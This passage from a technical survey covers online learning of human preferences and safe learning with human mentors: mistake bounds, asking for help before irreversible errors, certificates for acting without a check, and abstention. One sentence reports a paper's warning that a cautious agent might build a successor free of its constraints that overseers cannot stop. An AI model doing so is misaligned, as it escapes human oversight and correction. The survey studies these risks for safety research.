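3. There are infinitely many such regions, and the adversary may look for a vulnerable one as the game goes on. So imagine k uniformly random tasks in every round. If at least one of them falls in the area at which the adversary is aiming, use one of those as its task. This doesn't change the odds of any task. With σ = 0.01 and k = 2,000, the chance that this ever fails in 10,000 rounds is about 1 in 50,000.
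4. The adversary's tasks are then almost certainly among kT independent random ones. They can't hit a region more often than all the random tasks together do, and ordinary statistics limits that number for all regions at once.

The result is weaker than a mistake bound, since regret of order √T keeps growing. Haghtalab and colleagues also prove a lower bound of nearly the same order. Their upper bound covers answers that fit no candidate perfectly. *Agnostic Smoothed Online Learning without Knowledge of the Base Measure* (2024) shows that even when a candidate fits perfectly, an adversary can force mistakes of order √T if the learner doesn't know the distribution that replaces the uniform one. For a single threshold and σ = 0.01, that means at least 829 mistakes in a million rounds.

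Smoothing prevents endless mistakes over fractions of a cent, but not mistakes on features the learner is seeing for the first time. Even if each task concerns one of d features chosen at random, every learner must expect at least d/4 mistakes in the first d tasks, and about d/2 by the time all the features have appeared.

*Beyond Worst-Case Online Classification* (Montasser, Shetty and Zhivotovskiy, 2025) keeps the fully hostile adversary and relaxes the standard of comparison instead. The learner competes with the best rule that would still be right if the task shifted slightly. For the traveller, surcharges very close to the ceiling would then count against the rule as well as the learner. The regret again depends on the VC dimension, and only logarithmically on the size of the permitted shift.

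### When the learner picks the tasks

All these lower bounds assume that someone other than the assistant chooses the tasks. If the assistant could instead send the traveller a list of 100 priced hotel extras, and the traveller ticked those worth the price, the assistant would get answers to 100 questions at once.

Amin and colleagues' first theorem rests on this idea. They design a world in which the person may start in any state and either stays there or leaves for a reference state worth 0. The person stays in a state if its weight plus its task reward is positive. The agent sets all the task rewards in the middle of the ranges that are left, and so runs d binary searches side by side. Here are two of them, for true weights of 0.3 and −0.6:

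| Demonstration | First task reward | Human | Range left | Second task reward | Human | Range left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | stays | 0 to 1 | 0 | leaves | −1 to 0 |
| 2 | −0.5 | leaves | 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 | leaves | −1 to −0.5 |
| 3 | −0.25 | stays | 0.25 to 0.5 | 0.75 | stays | −0.75 to −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.375 | leaves | 0.25 to 0.375 | 0.625 | stays | −0.625 to −0.5 |

After n demonstrations, the midpoint of each weight's range is within 2⁻ⁿ of the true weight. Four demonstrations bring the error below 0.1, and seven bring it below 0.01, regardless of the number of weights.

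The count somewhat understates the human's effort, because each demonstration contains d decisions. With 100 weights and an accuracy of 0.01, the human makes 700 decisions, so the method reduces mistakes but not human effort.

In real tasks, an agent can seldom design the choices from which it learns a person's preferences. When someone needs a flight, for example, the options are whatever the airlines sell. To design the choices, the agent would have to invent both the situations and the rewards, and the person would have to act as they would if these were real. That is easy to arrange for hotel extras but hard for medical emergencies. The agent would also have to know every feature beforehand, since it can't set a reward for a feature that nobody has listed.

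#### Choosing only the order

An assistant with a backlog, such as 10,000 emails to sort, can't change the tasks but can choose which to do first. Diakonikolas, Kontonis and colleagues studied this in *Self-Directed Linear Classification* (2023), for yes-or-no questions decided by a weighted sum of d features. If the n tasks are spread evenly over all directions, a learner that chooses the order can make only on the order of d·log log n mistakes. If the order is random or chosen by an adversary, every learner makes at least on the order of d·log n mistakes. For a million tasks, log₂ n is about 20 and log₂ log₂ n is about 4.

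The learner starts with the tasks on which it is most confident. It is usually right about those, and when it is wrong, the mistake corrects its estimate far more than a mistake on a borderline task would. For an arbitrary set of tasks, a similar method labels 99% of them, and the number of mistakes it makes depends on d but not on n. With either method, the worst case is still at least on the order of d mistakes.

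#### A fixed menu with adjustable rewards

Amin and colleagues' fourth theorem covers an agent that can choose the task rewards but not the options. The agent sets R to the negative of its current estimate, so that all options look equally good to it. Any preference the human then shows must come from an error in the estimate. With order d²·log(d/ε) tasks, each weight can be found to within

ε·√((K − 1)/2) / spread,

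where K is the number of options and the *spread* measures how much the options differ in the direction in which they differ least. (Technically, it is the d-th largest singular value of the matrix of options after subtracting their average.)

If all flights on the menu are equally comfortable, the spread is zero, and no choice of rewards reveals the weight on comfort. If they are almost equally comfortable, the guarantee is very weak. For example, if three options have the features (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), the spread is 0.58, and the weights are guaranteed to be accurate to within 1.7ε. If the third option is (0, 0.01) instead, the bound worsens to 141ε. Even for ε = 0.01, this allows an error of 1.41, which makes the bound useless because the weights only range from −1 to 1.

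The theorem also holds only if the agent breaks ties in the worst possible way, because the human shows a better option only after a mistake. The agent doesn't know which way is worst, so it needs luck or help to choose it.

### Paying before deployment

The lower bounds assume a learner that knows nothing about the person. Amin and colleagues allow for prior knowledge by starting with a smaller set of utility vectors. If earlier data narrow every weight from a range of length 2 to one of length 0.2, then with 100 weights and ε = 0.1, the volume argument for the centroid caps mistakes at 302 instead of 804.

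Data about other people can also reduce the minimum number of mistakes. If 90% of travellers share the same sign on each of 100 independent features, an assistant that goes with the majority makes an average of 10 first-time mistakes per traveller rather than 50, though it makes 40 for a traveller who differs from the majority on 40 features. Correlated tastes help more. If everyone belongs to one of a limited number of known types, the halving algorithm's cap on mistakes applies, however many features there are. The losses in Dewasurendra's film experiment were so small partly because past ratings had already determined everything about a user except one direction.

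The other source of information is the person. People who cannot state exact weights may still be able to say that they hate night flights. Economists have long studied how to obtain such information by asking questions, which they call preference elicitation. A yes-or-no answer reveals the result of at most one coin toss, so learning 100 independent signs takes 100 answers, which prevent the 50 mistakes the learner would otherwise be expected to make.

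An interview before deployment is worthwhile where mistakes are serious and the features are known. It can't cover preferences that neither the developer nor the traveller thinks of until a task makes them relevant. The assistant can ask about those only when the task arrives, before it acts.

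## Irreversible errors and asking for help

The bounds so far treat every error as tolerable to the human, so a limit of ten errors is inadequate if one of them is fatal. Paul Christiano's forum post *Learning with Catastrophes* defines a catastrophe as an event so bad that we are not willing to let it happen even once. Its example is a self-driving car that speeds up to 65 mph in a residential area and hits a pedestrian. Plaut and colleagues use "catastrophe" for any *irreversible error*, one whose harm no later good behaviour can repair.

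### Why ordinary regret needs recoverable mistakes

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a simple example of a trap. An agent has two actions. One earns a reward of 1 each time, and the other leads to a state in which the agent never earns anything again. In a second possible world, the two actions are swapped. An agent that doesn't know which world it is in can only guess, and if it guesses wrong, it loses a million in reward over a million rounds. Learning from experience doesn't help, because the agent can't leave the trap once it has entered.

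Most of the theory avoids this problem by assumption. Some results assume the agent can recover from any state, and others reset it after each attempt. A third group measures regret against the best behaviour available from the agent's current state, so an agent in the trap has no further regret because all actions there are equally bad. Kosoy notes that algorithms with such guarantees for general environments eventually enter every trap they encounter, because they never stop exploring.

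Before acting, the learner can ask a *mentor*, a human or other trusted source, what to do. It can then find out about a dangerous action without trying it.

### The chance of surviving every round

Plaut and colleagues multiply payoffs across rounds instead of using the usual sum of losses. In their model, the payoff μₜ(x, y) is the probability that action y on input x causes no catastrophe in round t, given that none has happened before. The product over all rounds is therefore the probability that no catastrophe happens during the whole run.

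Under this measure, small risks matter. A risk of 1 in 10,000 per round leaves only a 37% chance of surviving 10,000 rounds. Even a shrinking risk can be too high. If the risk in round t is 1/t from the second round on, the average risk goes to zero, but the chance of surviving T rounds is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 and so on, which equals 1/T, or 1% after 100 rounds.

The mentor follows a fixed policy m, which need not be perfect. If the learner asks, it sees the mentor's action and takes it. Regret is the mentor's chance of survival minus the learner's:

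R_T = Π μₜ(xₜ, m(xₜ)) − Π μₜ(xₜ, yₜ).

If the mentor would have a 90% chance of surviving and the regret is 0.01, the learner has an 89% chance. In the conference slides by Plaut and colleagues, regret is instead the difference between the logarithms of the two products. That version is stricter when the mentor is unlikely to survive. If the mentor has a 1% chance of surviving and the learner has a 0.01% chance, the plain difference is less than 0.01, while the difference in logarithms is 4.6.

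The goal is for both the regret and the share of rounds in which the learner asks for help to go to zero as the horizon T grows. Regret here means the *total* added risk, not the average, so a learner that will work for longer has to be more careful from the start.

The learner never sees the payoffs, because in reality people see whether an accident happened and not how likely it was. All its information comes from the mentor's answers, so it needs some way to apply an answer to new inputs. Plaut and colleagues assume *local generalization*: for some constant L and any two inputs x and x′,

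|μₜ(x, m(x)) − μₜ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L·|x − x′|.

For example, a delivery drone might decide whether to fly based on the wind speed, with a human pilot as its mentor. If the pilot chose to fly in a 30 km/h wind, the drone can fly in a 31 km/h wind with an added risk of at most L times the difference between the two wind speeds. The pilot's decision is therefore a less useful guide at wind speeds further from 30 km/h.

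### Why a few questions can be too few

Local generalization alone is not enough to rule out catastrophe. Plaut and colleagues prove that any learner that asks for help on a share of inputs that goes to zero can be almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided. The inputs in their proof are random numbers between 0 and 1, so the result doesn't depend on an adversary choosing the order of tasks.

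The construction divides this range into f equal sections. In each section, a coin toss decides which of two actions is right. The right action always has a payoff of 1. The wrong action's payoff is 1 at both edges of the section and falls to 1 − L/(2f) in the middle, the lowest value that local generalization allows. Since both actions have a payoff of 1 at the edges, the sections are independent, and the mentor's answer in one section gives no information about the others.

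Suppose L = 1 and the learner asks 10,000 questions in a million rounds. If there are 20,000 sections, at least half never get a question. The learner has to guess there, so it is wrong in about 250,000 rounds. A wrong action has an average risk of 1/80,000, so these risks add up to about 3.1. The learner's chance of survival is therefore e^(−3.1), or about 4%, compared with 100% for the mentor.

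The number of sections must be neither too small nor too large. If there are fewer sections than questions, the learner can ask about every section. If there are as many sections as rounds, each mistake does so little harm that even a learner that is always wrong has about a 78% chance of surviving. But as long as the number of questions grows more slowly than T, some number of sections in between makes the regret tend to 1. This holds even if the learner knows L and all the inputs in advance.

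### Voting, and asking about unfamiliar inputs

The impossibility proof relies on mentors with arbitrarily complicated policies, because every section has its own coin toss. Plaut and colleagues therefore assume that the mentor's policy comes from a known class that is learnable in the ordinary sense, meaning that either the class has finite Littlestone dimension, or it has finite VC dimension and the adversary is smoothed. Their algorithm for two actions works as follows.

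1. Replace the class with a finite list of policies that approximates it, and give them all the same weight.
2. In each round, with a fixed probability, ask the mentor and lower the weight of every policy that would have acted differently.
3. Otherwise, draw a policy at random in proportion to the weights and see which action it proposes.
4. Among the recorded answers, find the nearest input on which the mentor took that same action. If it is further away than a set distance, ask the mentor. If not, take the proposed action.

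The weights limit how many mistakes the learner makes, and step 4 limits the risk of each one. If the mentor took the same action on an input at distance r, taking it now adds a risk of at most L·r, even if the action is wrong. A nearby input on which the mentor took the opposite action doesn't provide this bound.

The regret is then at most the number of mistakes times the largest risk of a single mistake. In what follows, n is the number of dimensions of the input and ε is a parameter that sets how cautious the learner is. Leaving out constants, logarithms and the size of the policy class, the learner makes about Tε mistakes, each with a risk of at most L·ε^(1/n). It asks √(T/ε) questions at random and about 1/ε because an input is unfamiliar. With the paper's choice of ε, the regret is of order T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the number of questions of order T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). For a million rounds and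 L = 1, these terms are:

| | One dimension | Ten dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Distance at which an input counts as unfamiliar | 0.0001 | 0.27 |
| Random questions | 100,000 | 720,000 |
| Questions about unfamiliar inputs | 10,000 | 520,000 |
| Mistakes | 100 | 1.9 |
| Regret | 0.01 | 0.52 |

(The two kinds of questions can fall in the same round.)

In ten dimensions, the learner asks in at least 72% of rounds, and the bound still allows an added risk of catastrophe of 52%, before counting the omitted factors. The learner would need 10⁴² rounds to reach the one-dimensional figures of one question in ten rounds and an added risk of 1%. Even in one dimension, it asks most of its questions at random, whether or not it is in doubt.

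Plaut and colleagues have a second algorithm for one-dimensional inputs that also works when an adversary chooses the exact inputs. Suppose the pilot flies only when the wind speed is at or below some limit. As with the traveller's ceiling, an adversary can keep asking about speeds closer and closer to the limit, so there is no finite cap on the number of mistakes. But these mistakes become almost harmless, because local generalization makes the wrong action nearly as safe as the right one close to the limit.

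The algorithm divides the range of speeds into buckets and asks once in each. When it has used a bucket often enough, it splits the bucket in half and asks again. If the range has length 1 and L = 1, starting with buckets of length 1/20,000 gives at most 100,000 questions in a million rounds and an added risk of at most 1%, with all constants included.

### When an action changes what comes next

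In this model, the mentor's score still depends on the inputs that the learner faced. This leaves a gap in the missed-connection example, where the learner's rebooking is compared with the mentor's rebooking from the same wrong airport. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) closes this gap by comparing separate T-round runs of the learner and the mentor from the same starting state. Regret is the mentor's expected total reward minus the learner's, with each round's reward between 0 and 1. A learner that enters a trap in the first round, while the mentor goes on to earn 1 per round, has a regret of T − 1.

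The proof has three reductions, each of which turns a guarantee for one problem into a guarantee for a harder one. The figures below are for a million rounds in one dimension, with L = 1 and a class of Littlestone dimension 1, again ignoring constants and logarithms.

1. **From constant to occasional feedback.** Take a learner that normally sees the right action in every round, and let it learn only from k randomly chosen rounds. Its expected number of mistakes over all T rounds is at most T/k times its cap for k rounds. With about 32,000 random questions, this gives 32 mistakes.
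2. **From few mistakes to avoiding catastrophe.** Let the learner also ask whenever the nearest relevant answer is more than 0.001 away. Each mistake then adds a risk of at most 0.001, for a total of 0.032.
3. **From avoiding catastrophe to earning reward.** This step doesn't change the algorithm. The reward regret is at most about T times the total added risk, here 32,000 out of a possible million.

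The third reduction works because the learner never sees the payoffs. Its guarantee therefore holds for all payoff functions that satisfy local generalization, including one that measures how likely the learner is to end up in worse states than the mentor. The proof splits the regret into the loss from being in worse states and the loss from acting worse once there. In the travel example, the first part is the harm of being at the wrong airport, and the second is the harm of rebooking poorly from it. A single mistake can lose at most the rewards of all later rounds, which gives the factor T.

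The guarantee holds for a single run without resets, even if the learner never sees the same state twice. This resolves a problem that the first paper left open. The average loss per round and the share of rounds in which the learner asks a question both go to zero, but they fall slowly when there are many dimensions. With ten dimensions and a million rounds, the bounds are about 530,000 questions and 530,000 in lost reward.

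The theorem again requires the mentor's policy to come from a known, learnable class. It also requires that taking the mentor's action from a similar state lead to similar next states. The learner must observe the full state and measure distances exactly. It learns only from the mentor's answers, not from rewards, so the theorem guarantees that it will nearly match the mentor but not that it will do better.

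### Advisors and lists of possible worlds

Vanessa Kosoy's forum post *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes an older approach that needs no measure of similarity. The agent starts with a list of possible worlds, which must include the true one, and a prior probability for each. It can delegate any action to an advisor who knows both the environment and the reward.

Suppose there are three actions. One leads to a trap, one does nothing and one earns a reward of 1, but the agent doesn't know which is which. The advisor almost never chooses the trap and chooses the good action slightly more often than the useless one. The agent delegates to the advisor in about t^(2/3) rounds, where t is its planning horizon, or 10,000 rounds for a horizon of a million. After that, it always takes the action that the advisor chose most often. An agent that always delegated would earn only about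 half of the possible reward, so this agent learns to do much better than its advisor.

However, the advisor has to be so careful that, in this example, its probability of stepping into the trap falls faster than e^(−t^(2/3)), which is e^(−10,000) when the horizon t is a million. The theorem also covers states in which someone has manipulated the advisor or tampered with its channel to the agent, but only if the advisor avoids those states as if everything after them were lost. Kosoy calls the assumption about the advisor unrealistically strong.

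Kosoy (2019) assumes an *ε-sane* advisor, who never takes an action that destroys long-term value and who, in every state, has a probability greater than ε of taking a best action. The agent has N hypotheses about the environment and the advisor. It repeatedly samples one according to its current beliefs and follows the best plan under that hypothesis, but it delegates to the advisor whenever any hypothesis it has not ruled out implies that the advisor would never take the planned action.

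As a share of the maximum reward, the bound on regret falls as t^(−1/4), where t is the horizon, while the bound on the number of delegations grows only as t^(1/4). For a horizon of a million, these terms are 0.03 and 32. But both bounds also contain a factor of N^(3/2), where N is the number of hypotheses. With ten hypotheses this factor is 32, which alone raises the bound on regret to 1, the largest possible loss.

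The assumption that an advisor never makes a fatal error may be too strong. In *Catastrophe Mitigation Using DRL*, Kosoy considers a hidden catastrophe that can strike at any time, like a fire smouldering in a wall. Every delay adds to the risk of permanent loss, so an advisor counts as sane only if they are already doing the best they can to prevent it.

### Spending a limited number of checks

In a *bandit* problem, a learner repeatedly chooses among several options and sees only the result of the one it chose. *Online Learning 2*, a forum post about an idea of Jessica Taylor's, adds catastrophes to this problem. Before deployment, the learner goes through an exploration phase in which catastrophic choices do no harm, because they happen in a simulation or are only reviewed by human overseers.

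If an adversary chooses the tasks, a learner can also mix the two phases and decide in every round whether to check its choice or carry it out. A check reveals the choice's reward and its risk of catastrophe, but earns nothing. The learner checks riskier choices more often and always checks those whose risk exceeds a threshold, so it never carries those out. Both the regret and the number of checks are then of order T^(5/6), or 100,000 for a million rounds, even if a catastrophe is 10²⁰ times as bad as an ordinary loss.

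For this, the learner needs an estimate of how often to check each choice. The estimates must never be too low, and their sum can be at most a constant factor above the ideal total. Anyone who can supply such estimates already knows a lot about where the dangers are. At least one option must also be safe in every round.

### Agents that expect the worst from anything new

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes an agent whose prior covers all computable environments and gives more weight to those with shorter descriptions. The true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent believes a reward of −L is possible, where L is large. Once it is used to high rewards, it sees little to gain and a lot to lose from trying anything new. If the expected value of its best plan falls to −1 or below, a mentor takes over for one step. Mentors also take over at random times,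 less and less often, so the agent can learn from them.

The agent does about as well as its best mentor, or better, in all but roughly T^(2/3) of the first T rounds. If L is large enough, the agent's own plans also never cause an event that a short program can recognise unless a mentor has already caused it. This covers catastrophes that no one has listed in advance. But each additional bit in the program doubles the required L, and the paper's bound on how often a mentor has to step in for safety is proportional to L. An event that takes 100 bits to describe needs an L of about 10³⁰, ignoring constants, which makes the bound useless.

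The agent also can't be computed exactly, and it avoids harmless novelties as well as dangerous ones. Ebtekar and Cohen warn that it might build a successor without its constraints, which a mentor might be unable to stop.

In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) study a learner that has no mentor. It can abstain, which always earns 0, or act, which earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. It knows one input on which acting is good, and the reward for acting changes only gradually with distance from that input. If very unusual inputs are common enough, a learner that always acts in the first round can have infinite expected regret. If all inputs are very unusual, the learner can't find out whether acting is good without risking disaster, so no method can guarantee that its average regret approaches zero.

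A cautious method achieves this when inputs are drawn independently from a fixed distribution. It acts only in a trusted region around the known input, and it stops acting in any part of that region once the losses so far prove that acting there is harmful. Since the reward can't drop suddenly, small losses give warning of large ones. But the bound becomes very weak when there are many features, as it does for Plaut and colleagues' learners.

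| Source | Who helps | What has to hold beforehand | Which dangers it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plaut and colleagues, 2024 | mentor, possibly fallible | known class of mentor policies, local generalization | a catastrophe in any round |
| Plaut and colleagues, 2025 | mentor, possibly fallible | the same, also for transitions between states | traps and lost rewards |
| *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* | advisor who knows the world and almost never errs fatally | the true world is on the list | traps, manipulation of the advisor |
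| Kosoy, 2019 | advisor who never errs fatally | finitely many hypotheses, states and actions | traps |
| Bandits with catastrophes | a harmless check of any choice | good estimates of how often to check, one safe option | catastrophes of any size |
| Ebtekar and Cohen | one or more mentors | the world is computable | events with a short description |
| Liaw and Plaut | nobody | one input where acting is good, gradual changes, independent inputs | losses of any size |

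### Similar inputs, opposite actions

Plaut and colleagues rely heavily on local generalization for their results. Without it, any mistake could be fatal, so the learner would have to avoid mistakes entirely. They prove that a learner cannot do this with few questions, even for a class of finite VC dimension and a smoothed adversary.

Yet two similar inputs can call for opposite actions. The 2025 paper discusses an assistant that assesses spots on X-rays. Spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm usually carry a similar risk of cancer, but if the risk jumps for spots over 3 mm, the assumption may fail for a representation that treats size as a single number. According to the paper, a better representation would place the two spots far apart, and it is enough for *some* suitable representation to exist. The learner only has to measure how far a new input is from earlier ones, without knowing that representation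 or the constant L.

Taken literally, this condition is too easy to meet. Payoffs lie between 0 and 1, so local generalization holds for any mentor if any two different inputs are at least 1/L apart. But then the learner treats every new input as unfamiliar and always asks for help. The reply therefore helps only if the representation also keeps most situations close together and has few dimensions.

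The learner also needs the representation to measure distances. The 2025 paper compares this requirement to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which it calls a major open problem. Suppose a travel assistant has ordered the same meal with nuts on 200 flights, and the mentor would have done so each time. On the next trip, the traveller brings a child with a severe nut allergy. If the input consists only of airline, route and time of day, the distance to an earlier flight can be zero, so the assistant orders the meal without asking.

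*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) generalizes the problem to any condition that holds throughout training and stops holding at deployment. In the example, the condition is that nobody on the trip has a nut allergy. A response is "saferous" if it is safe while the condition holds and dangerous otherwise. Every safe response in the training data is therefore also saferous, so the data can't show which of the two the system should learn.

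Ebtekar and Cohen's agent could in principle notice the change if the booking mentions the child, since "the first trip with a child" has a short description. But so does "the first trip on a Tuesday in March", and the agent can't tell which of these firsts is dangerous. Designers of a practical system can instead choose features that put known dangers far from ordinary cases. That would cover the allergy, but not a danger that nobody anticipated.

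## Knowing when a task needs no human check

The learners in the previous section ask for help when an input looks unfamiliar, but in most of the earlier loops a person has to judge or answer every task. With a mistake bound, it seems the person could stop checking once the number of ε-mistakes reaches the bound, and then let the system work alone. With ten weights and ε = 0.1, the learner that acts on the exact centroid makes at most 80 ε-mistakes, so it would need no supervision after the 80th.

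The learner will probably never make an 80th mistake, though. 80 is an upper bound, and the lower bound for the same case is only 5. If the learner makes 12 mistakes in total, a supervisor who waits for the 80th will check forever. If the supervisor stops checking after 12 mistakes and a long run without errors, the theorem still allows 68 more, and all of them could happen in the first week without checks.

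The learner can bound its remaining mistakes somewhat more tightly by computing the volume V of its candidate set than by counting past mistakes. Each mistake removes at least 1/e of the volume, and the volume never falls below (ε/2)ᵈ, so at most ln(V/(ε/2)ᵈ)/0.459 mistakes remain. With two weights and ε = 0.1, a candidate set with an area of 0.05 allows at most 6 more. The bound can fall quickly when a cut happens to remove much of the set. This learner cuts only after a mistake, so a run without mistakes leaves the bound unchanged, however long it lasts.

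### When the mistakes have run out

Suppose that from some round on, no task could make the agent commit another ε-mistake, even if the agent broke every tie in the worst way. Amin and colleagues state in their Proposition 2 that each weight in the agent's estimate is then within ε of the true weight, which means the agent has identified the person's preferences to that precision.

If any weight is off by more than ε, the proof constructs a task on which the assistant may make an ε-mistake. For example, suppose ε = 0.1 and the travel assistant estimates the weight on comfort as 0.1 when it is really 0.3. An available upgrade adds one unit of comfort but lowers task reward by 0.1. Under the assistant's estimate, the upgrade has no net value, so it may decline. The traveller would have gained 0.2, which is more than ε, so declining is an ε-mistake.

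The converse nearly holds too. If every weight is within ε/2 of its true value, no task can lead to a loss greater than ε, because the entries of two options differ by at most 2 in total. So, up to a factor of two, ruling out further mistakes is equivalent to knowing the preferences.

That condition covers every possible task, whereas a track record covers only the tasks that came up. Amin and colleagues mention an extreme case in which the same task keeps recurring. The agent copies the first demonstration and never errs again, although infinitely many utility vectors still fit that demonstration. They expect that the human can stop supervising once the agent has identified the preferences, but note that the agent can't ensure it identifies them while someone else picks the tasks.

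A supervisor who can design tasks has an advantage. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020) proposed a kind of driver's test for AI agents in *Value Alignment Verification*. They proved that, under certain conditions, a test with a constant number of questions can verify alignment across infinitely many environments. Like an interview before deployment, such a test covers only preferences that the examiner can express as questions.

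### A certificate for a single task

A learner can book a flight without knowing all the traveller's preferences, as long as the remaining uncertainty makes no difference to that booking. An action has an *agreement certificate* if it is within ε of the best option for every utility vector in the candidate set. If an action has a certificate, the learner may take it without a human check. Otherwise, it asks.

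For linear preferences, the certificate is easy to compute. Suppose the learner selects option a, and b is a rival. Under a utility vector u, b is better than a by u·(b − a), plus any difference in task reward. The set of candidate utility vectors has flat sides, so this quantity is largest at one of the set's corners, which a linear program can find. If the largest value is at most ε for every rival, a is certified. With K options, this requires K − 1 linear programs.

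The traveller from the first section chose flight A over B and C. If the weights are non-negative and add up to 1, that choice leaves a candidate set with four corners. The assistant then gets two new tasks, with each option scored on cheapness, speed and comfort, in that order. In the first, it can book D (0.8, 0.5, 0.4) or E (0.6, 0.7, 0.5). In the second, it can book F (0.7, 0.3, 0.2) or G (0.5, 0.4, 0.9).

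| Corner of the candidate set | Advantage of E over D | Advantage of G over F |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| (0.58, 0.42, 0) | −0.03 | −0.08 |
| (0.48, 0.22, 0.30) | −0.02 | 0.13 |
| (0.50, 0, 0.50) | −0.05 | 0.25 |

D is better than E at every corner, so the assistant can book it without asking. The second task has no certificate at ε = 0.1, because F might fall short by 0.25 and G by 0.20. The assistant asks, and the traveller picks F. That answer lowers the largest possible weight on comfort from 0.50 to 0.22.

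With the traveller's true weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, F scores only 0.02 higher than G, so either booking would have been fine. But the assistant could not have known that. Many of the questions an assistant must ask to obtain a certificate will look unnecessary afterwards.

An ellipsoid takes less memory than the exact candidate set and replaces each linear program with a formula, but it certifies fewer tasks. After its first demonstration, the parking car from the earlier example correctly chooses to drive on. But its ellipse still contains weights under which squeezing in would be better by 0.80, so the car has no certificate even for the task it has just seen. The exact candidate set would certify that task, because every weight vector left in it agrees with the demonstration.

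As long as the true utility vector is in the candidate set, no certified action can be an ε-mistake, whatever order the tasks come in. If a false answer has removed the true vector, as the driver's missed turn did, the remaining candidates may all agree on a wrong action, and the learner will take it without asking. This can also happen when every candidate lacks a relevant feature, such as a nut allergy.

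### The price of never being wrong

*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) studies learners that may answer "I don't know" but must otherwise be right. Each time a learner says "I don't know", it is told the correct answer. The theory limits the number of "I don't know" answers instead of the number of mistakes, even when tasks come in the worst possible order.

With N candidate rules, the simplest method answers only if all the remaining candidates agree, and otherwise asks. Each question eliminates at least one candidate, so N − 1 questions are enough. "Knows What It Knows" gives the example of a bar where one guest starts a fight whenever present, unless a second guest, the peacemaker, is there too. With 20 regular guests there are 380 possible pairs, so a learner needs at most 379 questions to predict fights without ever being wrong. The halving algorithm, which always answers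 with the majority of the remaining candidates, would make at most 8 mistakes.

The difference can be greater. Suppose exactly one of 1,000 items is forbidden. A learner that may err makes one mistake, as with the single refused airline in the first section, but a learner that must never err has to ask about each new item, because any of them could be the forbidden one. In the worst case it asks about 999 items before it can tell that the last one is forbidden. Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum used this example in *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions* to argue for allowing a few mistakes.

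Their method for one permitted mistake looks at how the candidates split on each task. If the minority has at least √N members, the learner asks, which eliminates at least √N candidates either way. If the minority is smaller, the learner goes with the majority. Should that be wrong, fewer than √N candidates remain, and from then on it answers only if they all agree. This takes at most 2√N questions. If k mistakes are allowed, the same idea needs at most (k + 1)·N^(1/(k+1)) questions. The table applies this formula to 1,000 candidates of any kind, except in the first row, which uses the limit of N − 1 questions from above, and in the last, where a majority vote alone is enough:

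| Mistakes allowed | Questions, at most |
|---|---|
| 0 | 999 |
| 1 | 63 |
| 2 | 30 |
| 3 | 22 |
| 9 | 0 |

A slightly better threshold lowers the 63 to about 45. Allowing a first mistake saves far more questions than allowing any later one, but that saving is of little value if the mistake is irreversible.

Sometimes the learner can make sure that its mistakes are harmless. Suppose a guest may be allergic to any of 100 ingredients. Under Sayedi and colleagues' method, the cook refuses to serve any dish that contains a known allergen. Otherwise, the cook asks if the dish contains exactly one ingredient of unknown status, and assumes the dish is unsafe if it contains two or more. The only possible mistake is a false alarm, where the cook rejects a safe dish, and each one shows that at least two ingredients are safe. With M false alarms, the cook asks at most 100 − 2M questions and never serves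 an allergen.

#### The price for linear preferences

The number of questions a learner with d unknown weights must ask depends on what the answers reveal. Li, Littman and Walsh describe a driver who sees the exact cost of each road after taking it. The driver can calculate the cost of a new road if its features are a linear combination of those of earlier roads, so d questions are enough.

If the learner sees only choices, the number of times it must ask can grow exponentially with d. Suppose there are ten weights, each between −1 and 1, and ε = 0.1. Each task offers a package containing a tenth of a unit of every feature, either positive or negative, in exchange for giving up 0.89 in task reward. A package is worth at most 1, and only to someone whose weights are all at the extremes and match the package's signs. There are 1,024 such packages, and a person with weights near zero refuses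 them all. Each refusal rules out only the candidates near one corner of the cube, because the package is worth at most 0.8 at any other corner. The learner therefore has no certificate for the next package and has to ask 1,024 times in total. With 15 weights, it asks 32,768 times.

A learner that acts on the centroid would refuse every package, correctly, without a single question. In the worst case it makes 80 mistakes with ten weights and 120 with 15. Requiring a certificate for every action can therefore cost far more human effort than correcting mistakes would, and it pays only where a mistake is much worse than a question. (*Knows what it knows* learning is the limiting case, as *Online Learning with Abstention* (2017) points out, in which a mistake has an infinite cost and a question a finite one.)

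### Ordinary tasks with hostile ones mixed in

Most deployments fall between purely random tasks and purely hostile ones, and Goel, Hanneke and colleagues (2023) proposed a model of this middle case in *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention*. Ordinary tasks come independently from a fixed distribution, but an adversary can insert any number of other tasks. The correct answers still follow a rule from a known class. In every round the learner either answers or abstains, and it never finds out which tasks the adversary inserted. Every wrong answer counts against the learner, but abstaining does so only on ordinary tasks.

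The learner can do much better if it knows the distribution of ordinary tasks. *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) describes a learner that makes at most v·ln(1 + T)/ln(4/3) mistakes in T rounds, where v is the VC dimension, and abstains on at most two ordinary tasks on average. For the traveller's price ceiling, v is 1, so the learner makes at most 48 mistakes in a million rounds. If it could not abstain, an adversary could force a mistake in every round.

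For the ceiling, the method roughly works by tracking the gap between the highest accepted surcharge and the lowest refused one. While ordinary surcharges still fall in this gap, the learner gives the answer that, if correct, leaves the more probable part of it, so every mistake removes at least half of the gap's probability. Once an ordinary surcharge would land there less than about once in T rounds, the learner may abstain inside the gap. An adversary that then aims at ever finer gaps can cause only abstentions.

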